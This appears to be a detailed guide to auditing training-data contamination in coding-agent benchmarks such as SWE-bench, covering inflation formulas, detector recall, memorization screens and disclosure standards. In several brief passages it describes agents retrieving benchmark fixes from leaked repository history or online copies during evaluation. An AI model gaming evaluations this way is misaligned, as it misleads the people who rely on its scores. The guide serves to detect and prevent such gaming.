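A developer can remove this bias by making every choice on the validation set, then evaluating the chosen version on a test set that played no part in those choices. The score is still noisy, but the noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Liu and colleagues used Pro as their test set and kept the settings they had chosen on Verified.

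Their results show why a second benchmark is useful. The model trained on the curated tasks scored 65.0% on Verified, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on R2E-Gym alone. On one version of Pro, both models scored 38.3%. On the other, the model trained on curated tasks did slightly worse overall (59.7% against 60.5%) but better on the Python tasks (68.1% against 64.8%). The gain may be real but limited to Python, the only language in the training data.

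SWE-bench Pro is an imperfect test set because OpenAI found broken tasks in it and no one has reported checking it for overlap with Liu and colleagues' training data. A test set also stops being untouched once the developer sees the result and then changes the model.

A developer who wants to report only Verified could choose a version using 250 instances and report its score on the other 250. At a resolved rate of 60%, this raises the standard error due to task sampling from about 2.2 to 3.1 points. To keep the smaller error, the developer could instead run the chosen version again on all 500 instances and report only the new runs. This removes the effect of luck in the original runs, but not any advantage the version has on these particular tasks.

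### What an auditor should request

| Item | What to request | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment version | Exact version of the images, number of instances scored, reason for each exclusion | Older images may contain the fixes |
| Network policy | What the agent could reach while working, and how the developer enforced the limits | A block on one site leaves copies elsewhere |
| History state | Result of a check for later commits inside the running containers | Cleanup can fail without an error message |
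| Configurations tried | Number of checkpoints, settings and prompts evaluated on Verified, runs of each, rule for choosing | The best of 30 scores is more inflated than the best of three |
| Successful trajectories | Number reviewed, method, number in which the agent retrieved the fix | The agent may have found a route that nobody closed |

The version of the agent software belongs in the first row too. Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its software for Verified in February 2026, so its earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

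The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the AI company Poolside, covers much of this list. Poolside found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to some form of retrieval. It removed the leaked history from the affected images, ran every reported evaluation on the corrected images, and submitted its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It then checked all its evaluation runs with a model trained or prompted to spot these strategies, followed by manual review, and found no significant cheating.

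An agent that resolves 60% of Verified produces 300 successful trajectories per run, so a model can screen all of them for retrieved fixes and a person can read the ones it flags. The person should also read a random sample of the rest, in case the model missed any. If a sample of 60 contains no retrieved fixes, up to 5% of the unflagged trajectories could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

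## Calculating how far overlap could move a resolved rate

An audit may identify benchmark instances in the training data, or it may find none but leave some doubt about whether the search would have caught any overlap. Either way, the auditor can estimate how much overlap could have raised the resolved rate. Ten overlapping instances out of 500 make little difference to a single score, but they can account for most of the gap between two close scores.

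### The basic adjustment

Suppose that k of the benchmark's N instances overlap with the training data. The agent resolves a share r_o of the overlapping instances and a share r_c of the remaining ones, which form the clean subset. The reported rate R is the weighted mean of the two:

R = (k/N) · r_o + (1 − k/N) · r_c

Subtracting r_c from both sides gives the inflation:

R − r_c = (k/N) · (r_o − r_c)

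This figure is the true inflation only if the agent would have resolved the overlapping instances at the clean rate without the overlap. At worst, it would have failed all of them. The table shows the inflation in both cases for an agent that resolves 325 of 500 instances (65.0%).

| Overlapping instances | Resolved among these | Clean subset | Inflation by the formula | Largest possible inflation |
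| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 315/490 = 64.3% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 7 | 318/490 = 64.9% | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 50 | 275/450 = 61.1% | 3.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 40 | 285/450 = 63.3% | 1.7 points | 8.0 points |

The worst case is realistic if the overlapping instances are among the roughly 82 that the audit in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found seriously flawed. Some of these instances have tests that check for things the issue never mentions. An agent working only from the issue will usually fail such a test, but one trained on the instance may pass.

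The formula is least reliable for very high scores. R&D World (2026) lists a Verified score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If 50 overlapping instances were all among its successes, the clean subset would give 95.0%, an inflation of only 0.5 points. But at 95.5% the model failed only about 22 instances, so it must have passed at least roughly 60 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but a high clean rate may also depend on memory. In that case, the clean rate is a poor estimate of what the model would have scored without any exposure.

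### Comparison with sampling error

Even without any overlap, the score depends on which 500 issues happen to be in the benchmark. At a resolved rate of 65%, the standard error from this source is √(0.65 · 0.35 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points. According to the formula, ten resolved overlaps inflate the score by a third of a standard error, about 29 inflate it by one standard error, and 50 inflate it by nearly two.

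Overlap can matter even when it shifts a score by less than the standard error, because it normally raises the score, while sampling error is equally likely to raise or lower it.

The standard error should also reflect the number of tasks, not the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from Terminal-Bench-Science, where the standard error on 70 tasks was 3.5 to 4.5 points even with at least ten attempts per task. On two thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so repeating them adds little information.

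*SWE Atlas* reports 43.49% ± 3.32 for GPT-5.4, treating three attempts at each of 284 tasks as 852 independent trials. If all three attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the margin would be 5.8 points. The correct margin is somewhere in between. An auditor who used the smaller margin could mistake ordinary sampling error for a sign of contamination.

### Differences in difficulty

Removing instances changes the score only if the agent does better or worse on them than on the rest. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 instances it can't run would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The model had resolved about ten of the 16, which is close to its overall rate.

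The clean subset can differ much more from the full benchmark if a detector chooses it. For a GPT-5 agent built with the OpenHands software, Wu and colleagues flagged 351 instances as contaminated and kept 149:

| Expected time for a developer | Resolved, all 500 | Resolved, clean subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 165/194 (85%) | 38/48 (79%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 179/261 (69%) | 53/79 (67%) |
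| 1 to 4 hours | 14/42 (33%) | 5/21 (24%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1/3 | 0/1 |
| Total | 359/500 (71.8%) | 96/149 (64.4%) |

The clean score is 7.4 points lower, but the clean subset has a larger share of long tasks. To adjust for this, the auditor can apply the success rates from the clean subset to the mix of tasks in the full benchmark:

(0.792 · 194 + 0.671 · 261 + 0.238 · 42 + 0 · 3) / 500 ≈ 67.7%

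The drop is now 4.1 points. Because the adjusted score comes from only 149 instances, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so there may be no real drop.

Time estimates are a coarse measure of difficulty, and tasks in the same time band can still differ in how clearly the issue describes the problem. The base model's results on the same instances offer a better adjustment. If b_o and b_c are the base model's rates on the overlapping and clean instances, the auditor can compare the two gains from training:

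adjusted inflation = (k/N) · [(r_o − b_o) − (r_c − b_c)]

Suppose that the base model resolved 237 instances (47.4%) and the trained model 325. There are 50 overlapping instances, of which the trained model resolved 40. The simple formula gives an inflation of 1.7 points whatever the base model did, but the adjusted one depends on how many of the 50 it had already resolved:

| Base model's successes on the 50 | Gain on overlapping instances | Gain on clean instances | Adjusted inflation |
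| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 16.0 points | 17.8 points | −0.2 points |
| 20 | 40.0 points | 15.1 points | 2.5 points |

If the base model had already resolved 32, the overlapping instances were just easier than average. If it had resolved only 20, they were harder than average, and the simple formula underestimates the inflation.

This adjustment works poorly when few instances overlap. With ten, one extra success changes the gain by 10 percentage points. The adjustment also needs tasks that the base model failed but training could help it solve, and there were few of these among the 17 overlapping tasks in the MindForge audit. It doesn't count any benefit from memorized fixes already included in the base model's score.

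### When the search finds nothing

If the search finds no overlap, the formula gives an inflation of zero, but the search may have missed some. If the detector has a recall of 0.6 and its misses are independent, it misses all k true overlaps with probability 0.4ᵏ. For four overlaps that is 2.6%, so finding nothing would be fairly good evidence that there are fewer than four.

The conclusion depends heavily on the recall. The last column below again assumes an agent that resolved 325 of 500 instances, including every overlapping instance that the check missed.

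| Detector recall | Chance of missing all four overlaps | Most overlaps that could remain, at 95% confidence | Inflation by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 points |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 3 | 0.2 points |
| 0.3 | 24% | 8 | 0.6 points |
| 0.08 | 72% | 35 | 2.6 points |

A recall of 0.08 means finding 4 of 50 planted issues, as in the earlier recall test example, where a language model had written the issues from the gold patch.

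Misses are rarely independent, because overlaps from one source tend to have the same form. Suppose the recall is 0.6 because 60% of the planted issues keep their original wording, and the search finds all of those but none of the rewritten ones. If all four overlaps come from a task pool that rewrites its issues, the search will miss all four. If the auditor doesn't know whether the pool rewrites its issues, the chance of missing all four could be as high as 40%.

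Wu and colleagues' detector shows the same pattern. In 87% of the cases that its patch search missed, the training data had included an older copy of the repository with the fix, but the later copy they searched no longer contained the fix. The search missed the other 13% because the code had been heavily rewritten. It's therefore better to calculate a separate bound for each form of overlap, using that form's recall, than to use one average.

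Reading a random sample of the training data by hand can find overlap that the detector misses. If a reviewer reads 300 random rows and finds no overlap, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of overlapping rows is about 1%. This bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, and it is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. In a training set of 7,500 rows, the size of the main set in Arctic-SWE, up to about 75 rows could still overlap.

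That is a weak guarantee, because if those 75 rows were 75 different Verified instances and the agent resolved them all, its resolved rate on the clean subset would be 250/425, or 58.8%, 6.2 points below the reported 65.0%. If only ten rows overlapped, a sample of 300 would miss all ten about two thirds of the time. The reviewer would have to read about 1,940 rows for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

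A random sample is therefore more useful for measuring common problems, such as unclear issues, than for finding a few benchmark tasks. The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every overlap, which is unlikely unless they can compare each sampled task with the most similar Verified instances.

### Comparing two training sets

Researchers often train the same model on two datasets to see which is better. Let δ be the average amount by which overlap raises the chance of resolving an affected instance. For training sets A and B:

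measured difference = true difference + (k_A/N) · δ_A − (k_B/N) · δ_B

The effect of the overlap cancels only if k · δ is the same for both sets. An equal number of overlapping rows isn't enough, because a row in one set may help more than a row in the other.

The Flask tasks in Liu and colleagues' main set and control set probably differ in quality, which is a problem for their argument that the Flask overlap cancels because each set contains one such task. The tasks' pull request numbers suggest that both came from SWE-rebench or Scale-SWE. The reviewing model rejected all the control tasks from those two pools, usually because the tests accepted wrong patches or rejected correct ones. The Flask task in the main set passed that review, so training on it may well have taught the model more about Flask than training on the control task did.

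The model may also have practiced one task more than the other. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once the model had solved it in all eight attempts of a group. By step 250, they had dropped 35.3% of the main set and 23.8% of the control set. They don't report how often either Flask task came up in training.

Their conclusion is still sound, because practice on Flask can affect only one of the 483 instances, or 0.2 points of the score.

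Overlap may not cancel even when both sets contain the same tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained on the same 4,889 tasks with the original tests and with stricter ones. If one of those tasks had been a Verified instance, the stricter tests might have rewarded the correct fix more reliably and so raised the benchmark score more.

Overlap matters more when two scores are close. Suppose model A resolves 325 of the 500 instances and model B resolves 310, for a lead of 3.0 points. A alone resolves 45 instances and B alone resolves 30. Because both models attempt the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 if they had attempted separate samples. Suppose also that ten of the 45 instances that only A resolved were in A's training data. Without them, A resolves 315 of 490 and B resolves 310 of 490, and the lead falls to 1.0 point.

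The fairest way to compare the models is to remove every instance that overlaps with either training set from both scores. Removing different instances from each score would compare the models on different tasks.

### Anthropic's screening for memorization

A developer can also look for overlap in the model's answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic does this for SWE-bench. A Claude model compares each of the model's patches with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the fix was memorized. It treats code copied word for word and distinctive comments as evidence of memorization, and gives little weight to similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The developer can then exclude instances above a chosen probability and recalculate the resolved rate.

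The flagged instances will mostly be successes, because a patch that closely resembles the gold patch usually passes the tests. Suppose the agent resolves 325 of 500 instances (65%) without any memorization, and the screen wrongly flags 20 of its correct patches. Excluding those 20 instances lowers the resolved rate to 305/480, or 63.5%, a drop of 1.5 points caused entirely by false flags.

The developer can estimate this bias by running the same screen on issues from after the model's training cutoff. Any drop there comes from the screen itself. The screen can also miss a memorized fix that the model wrote differently. Reporting scores at several probability thresholds is therefore better than relying on one.

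Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 has no Verified score. It reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, 89.1% on Multilingual and 54.7% on Multimodal, each averaged over five attempts. The section with these results doesn't report scores with flagged problems removed or mention a memorization screen. This matters most for small improvements, such as Fable 5.1's 1.2-point lead over Fable 5 on Pro, which is about nine of the 731 problems.

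In the same document, Anthropic is more open about contamination in ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark. It says that the training data may overlap with the period the problems come from and that it hasn't checked whether any of them were included.

### Repository knowledge and fresh tasks

These calculations cover only specific instances that the model may have seen and don't bound the effect of general familiarity with a repository. Training on Django tasks may raise the success rate on both overlapping and clean Django instances. If so, the effect largely cancels out of r_o − r_c but still raises the clean score.

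If a model gained 4.3 to 6.6 points on Django tasks, as Shen and colleagues' specialist did, its overall Verified score would rise by 2 to 3 points, even if no instance overlapped. This can be larger than the effect of a few overlapping instances.

Fresh tasks, created after a model's training ended, can help to measure these broader effects. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live both collect recent GitHub issues for this purpose. The developers of *SWE-rebench* ran seven open models on Verified and on issues from March and April 2025, and all seven did worse on the newer issues. These are the results for four of them, along with their scores on issues from January:

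| Model | Verified | January 2025 | March–April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

The developers suggest that contamination may have inflated some Verified scores. But the newer issues come from different repositories, and people didn't review them individually as they did for Verified. The developers acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unclear or impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores even for an uncontaminated model.

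Comparing the two DeepSeek versions avoids part of this problem, because both attempted the same tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on Verified, 2.6 points higher on the January issues, and 0.6 points lower on the March–April issues. The March–April result would fit an improvement specific to Verified, but the January result fits that explanation less well. The published percentages imply only 117 tasks for January and 105 for March–April, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

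A fresh set of 105 tasks is also too small for an agent developer to detect an inflation of 2 or 3 points in the gain on Verified. If training raises the resolved rate by 17.6 points and changes the outcome on 30% of tasks, the standard error of the gain is about 2.3 points on Verified and 5.1 points on the fresh set. The difference between the two gains then has a standard error of 5.6 points.

Fresh tasks can also end up in training data. The 294 tasks in the SWE-rebench benchmark are part of the same public release that developers use to train agents, and Zhu and colleagues made fine-tuning examples from SWE-bench-Live. A developer who uses either benchmark as a comparison should choose issues newer than the latest training data and check them for overlap the same way they check Verified.

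## Writing and judging a contamination statement

A contamination statement should claim only what the checks behind it can show. OpenAI claimed more than that in its first report on GPT-4, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The report presented strong results on Codeforces programming problems as free of contamination. A Twitter user then showed that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

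### What each result supports

| Result | Claim it supports | Stronger claim it doesn't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ID match | No task with a readable ID is a Verified instance under the same ID or pull request number | No Verified issue or fix is in the data |
| No repository match | No task is listed under any of the 12 repositories | The data contains no code from those repositories |
| No lexical match at a stated threshold and recall | A search that finds a known share of planted copies found none in the fields it covered | The data contains no reworded or newly described version of a Verified task |
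| No memory found by a stated probe | These prompts didn't draw out the fixes for the instances tested | The model doesn't remember the benchmark |
| No score change on the clean subset | Leaving out the flagged instances doesn't change the resolved rate | Contamination didn't raise the score |

Even a developer with all five results can't state that the model is uncontaminated, because the base model may have memorized a fix that the probe didn't detect.

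A memory probe needs its recall measured, just as a text search does. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash an issue and the path of a file that the fix changed, and asked for the key code change. A program then looked for lines that exactly matched the accepted patch and flagged 3 of 168 answers. Two of the researchers read about 80 of the answers and agreed that five reproduced specific parts of the patch, but the program had flagged only one of those five. The researchers call this a measurement failure and draw no conclusion about how often the models remember fixes.

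### What a report should contain

Zhang and colleagues set a fairly low standard, which a developer meets by either releasing the training data or giving an overlap figure for the public benchmarks it reports, with a clear description of the method. Only 9 of the 30 models they reviewed in 2024 met it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its evaluations. The two reviews used different criteria, so they don't show whether disclosure got worse.

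For an agent evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, the report should contain at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Name, version, number of records, and the training stages they cover |
| Benchmark | Version and number of instances |
| Fields searched | Parts of each training record, and parts of each instance |
| Normalisation | How the program split the text, and what it did with case, line numbers and JSON |
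| Thresholds | Each value with its formula, and whether the auditor set it before seeing the results |
| Recall | Planted overlaps found, out of how many, for each form of alteration |
| Hits | Number flagged, number someone read, and what they turned out to be |
| Removals | Training records deleted, and IDs of the instances left out of the second score |
| Scores | Resolved rate with and without those instances, as counts |
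| Not searched | Missing records, shortened outputs, pretraining data, the teacher's training data |

The formula matters because different measures give very different figures for the same match. Zhang and colleagues show this with a 12-word sentence that has ten 3-grams, three of which also occur in the training data. The overlap is 100% if one shared 3-gram is enough to count the whole sentence, 30% as the share of 3-grams that match, and 58% as the share of words those matches cover. They call the 30% figure "Jaccard overlap", although they calculate it as containment, with the whole training set in place of a single record.

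A description of the method also lets readers work out what overlap it would miss. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each test item and searched for them in the training data. If the data contained an exact copy of half of a long item, this check would miss it about one time in eight, because all three strings would come from the other half.

Thresholds can also depend on the scores. For Llama 3.1, Meta chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, picking the one that showed the largest significant benefit from contamination. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but the resulting shares of contaminated items aren't comparable between benchmarks.

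### A weak statement rewritten

Suppose that the developers of an invented dataset, Tern-SWE, write: "We found no overlap with SWE-bench Verified." A full statement of the same audit might read:

> We fine-tuned our model on Tern-SWE 1.2, which has 8,000 trajectories on 3,200 tasks from 412 repositories. We compared it with all 500 instances of SWE-bench Verified, using the dataset revision given in the appendix. No task had the same fix commit as an instance, or the same repository and pull request number after we followed repository renames. Fifty tasks had no pull request number, so we compared only their commits. Fourteen tasks come from pydata/xarray, which has 22 instances in Verified and is the only repository the two datasets share. We searched prompts, reasoning, commands, tool outputs and final patches for 13-grams of words and numbers, ignoring case and removing line numbers. We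 flagged any trajectory that contained a 13-gram created by a gold patch, or at least 10% of an issue's 13-grams. We set both rules in advance. In a test with 50 planted overlaps of each type, the search found all 50 exact copies of issues, 48 fixed files, 44 reworded issues and 5 issues that a model had written from the gold patch. The search flagged 61 trajectories, and one of us read them all. Fifty-two contained only boilerplate. Nine showed the fixed code for four xarray instances, in files the agent had opened while working on later bugs. We found these after training, so they remain in the data. The model resolved 290 of 500 instances (58.0%), or 287 of 496 (57.9%) without those four. We did not search the training data of the base model or the teacher, or the parts of 120 tool outputs that we had cut before saving. We also did not test whether the model had memorized any instances.

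The short version was true of the task IDs but left out four leaked fixes. The full version shows that these fixes barely affect the score. It also shows a more serious weakness in the search, which found only 5 of the 50 issues written from a gold patch. If a language model wrote many of Tern-SWE's issues, the lack of matching issue text is weak evidence against overlap.

An abstract is too short to include all this, but it can still be accurate: "No Tern-SWE task matches a SWE-bench Verified instance by pull request or commit, but tool outputs contain the fixes for four instances."

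### Letting outsiders repeat the check

Developers often can't publish their trajectories, for example because the trajectories contain customers' code. They may still be able to publish a list giving each task's repository, pull request number, base commit and fix commit. Anyone could then repeat the identifier checks, or run them against benchmarks released later.

Repeating the text search takes more preparation. The developer normalises the training text, splits it into 13-grams, and publishes a hash of each one and the code. An outsider runs the same code on a gold patch and looks for the resulting hashes in the published list, without seeing the training text.

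A Bloom filter makes such a list smaller. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at first, in which each n-gram sets several bits to 1. If any of an n-gram's bits is still 0, the n-gram was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, though other n-grams may have set the same bits. Marone and Van Durme proposed publishing filters like this in *Data Portraits* (2023). The developers of the code model StarCoder did so for their training data, using strings of 50 characters. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the filter takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the data's size. The filter can't check shorter strings and doesn't screen out common code.

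A filter for agent data would be much smaller. If Tern-SWE's trajectories average 20,000 tokens, they contain at most 160 million distinct 13-grams. A filter that wrongly reports 1 in 100 absent n-grams as present would need about 190 MB. That error rate is too high, because an issue with 150 n-grams would have a 78% chance of at least one false match. Reducing the rate to one in a million would take about 575 MB, and searching for 500 such issues would then produce 0.08 false matches on average.

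Even a correct match shows only that an n-gram occurs somewhere in the data. Twenty matches for one issue could come from twenty unrelated trajectories, so the outsider would have to ask the developer to look up the matches.

Publishing hashes also carries some privacy risk, because anyone can test a guess. If a 13-gram consists of twelve predictable words and a short password, an attacker can hash it with candidate passwords until one matches. The developer should remove secrets before hashing. Adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each item before hashing prevents guessing, but it also prevents outsiders from searching the hashes.

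Salted hashes are instead useful for stopping a developer from showing auditors only clean records. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) have the data holder register a salted hash of every item with several independent servers. A public source of random numbers then determines which items the holder must reveal. The holder can't predict the numbers beforehand, and any change to an item afterwards would be detected.

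The method can't show that the holder registered everything. A developer could leave the overlapping trajectories out of the list, or register a different dataset from the one used in training. Because the method checks only a random sample, it can also miss rare problems. If 10% of the items are revealed, the chance of finding at least one bad item is more than 99% when there are fifty, but only 10% when there is one.

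Outsiders can also write the search program and have the developer run it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with several companies. One of them, Writer, ran their script on its pretraining and instruction data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets. Almost all the companies were willing to share a score for each test item, but not the item's ID or the matching n-grams. For SWE-bench, such scores would show how many instances overlap but not which ones, so outsiders couldn't calculate the resolved rate with the overlapping instances excluded.

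### Recent proposals

Yang, Qin and colleagues would keep evidence for different kinds of contamination separate. For each benchmark setup, they consider whether the answers could have been in the training data, whether the agent could look them up during evaluation, and whether the evaluation software exposed them. They rate each possibility open, partial, closed or unknown.

Yang, Qin and colleagues treat a text match or a search result only as a lead. Someone has to read the source and confirm which benchmark it concerns, how the information could have reached the model and which version was affected. They count missing evidence as unknown, not as a sign that there was no contamination. For example, records show that one agent visited online copies of the GAIA benchmark 29 times, but they were assessing a different agent on GAIA, so they left that agent's entry as unknown.

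The scheme was applied to nine setups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on many benchmarks. None of the 27 ratings was "closed", but leaks were confirmed in only four setups. A drawback is that "closed" requires complete negative evidence, which hardly anyone has. All nine setups received "partial" for training exposure, so that rating doesn't help a reader choose between them.

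They were similarly careful with a file-path test like the one in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They paired Verified issues with other bug fixes of similar size and date from the same repository, and dropped any pair in which either issue named the file. In the 100 remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71 of the Verified issues and 61 of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 percentage points, so they call the result inconclusive. Even a difference of zero wouldn't have ruled out memorization, because the other fixes were also public before the model's training cutoff.

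*AgentSeal*, a report on Hugging Face's forum about a tool of the same name, makes similar distinctions for the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro:

| Kind of evidence | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Public availability | Text from the gold patch is in other public repositories for 234 tasks (32%) |
| Corpus membership | 12 tasks overlap with the tool's own index of code; 76 source repositories are probably in The Stack v2 |
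| Timing | Unknown, because the tool had no merge dates |
| Memorization | Not tested |

The report warns against treating 32% as a contamination rate, since some of the copies may be forks or come from people running the benchmark. The figure of 76 repositories must be a mistake or a count of something else, because SWE-bench Pro's public tasks come from only 11 repositories. The distinction between evidence that a patch was available and evidence that a model trained on it is still useful for agent training data. A developer who finds a gold patch in a public fork has shown that it is available, but still has to search the trajectories to find out whether the model trained on it.

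In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, that part would get a second score. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, whose contents are secret.

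Ganhotra also criticizes OpenAI for publishing the findings of its SWE-bench audits without labels for each task, so nobody else can calculate a score on the tasks that OpenAI considers sound. But most of the proposed trail concerns the benchmark. Leaderboard operators can't search a developer's trajectories and could at most refuse to list a score that comes without an overlap report.

### What disclosure costs

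All of this takes time. Two members of Yang, Qin and colleagues' team independently made 117 judgments about the nine setups and agreed on 90 (77%) before discussing the rest. They agreed on whether a leak had occurred, and of what kind, for only four of the nine. A small team releasing a dataset probably doesn't have time for that, but it can publish its task list and search code with little extra work. A bigger obstacle for companies is weak incentives, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the limited adoption of their shared search program, although Writer, Meta and Cohere had shown interest.

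Publishing the matches can also make contamination worse. A report that prints each matched passage next to its gold patch puts another copy of the answers online, where a crawler may collect it for the next training set. *AgentSeal*'s report includes 228 links to copies of gold patches, which let readers verify the findings, but an agent with network access could follow them too.

OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark data posted online with passwords and canary strings, which are unique markers for files that should be left out of training. They work only if developers filter for them, and they are lost when someone copies a passage without its marker. Most readers need only the instance ID, the ID of the training record, the field that matched and the length of the match. The developer can keep the matched text in a password-protected archive for anyone who wants to check it.
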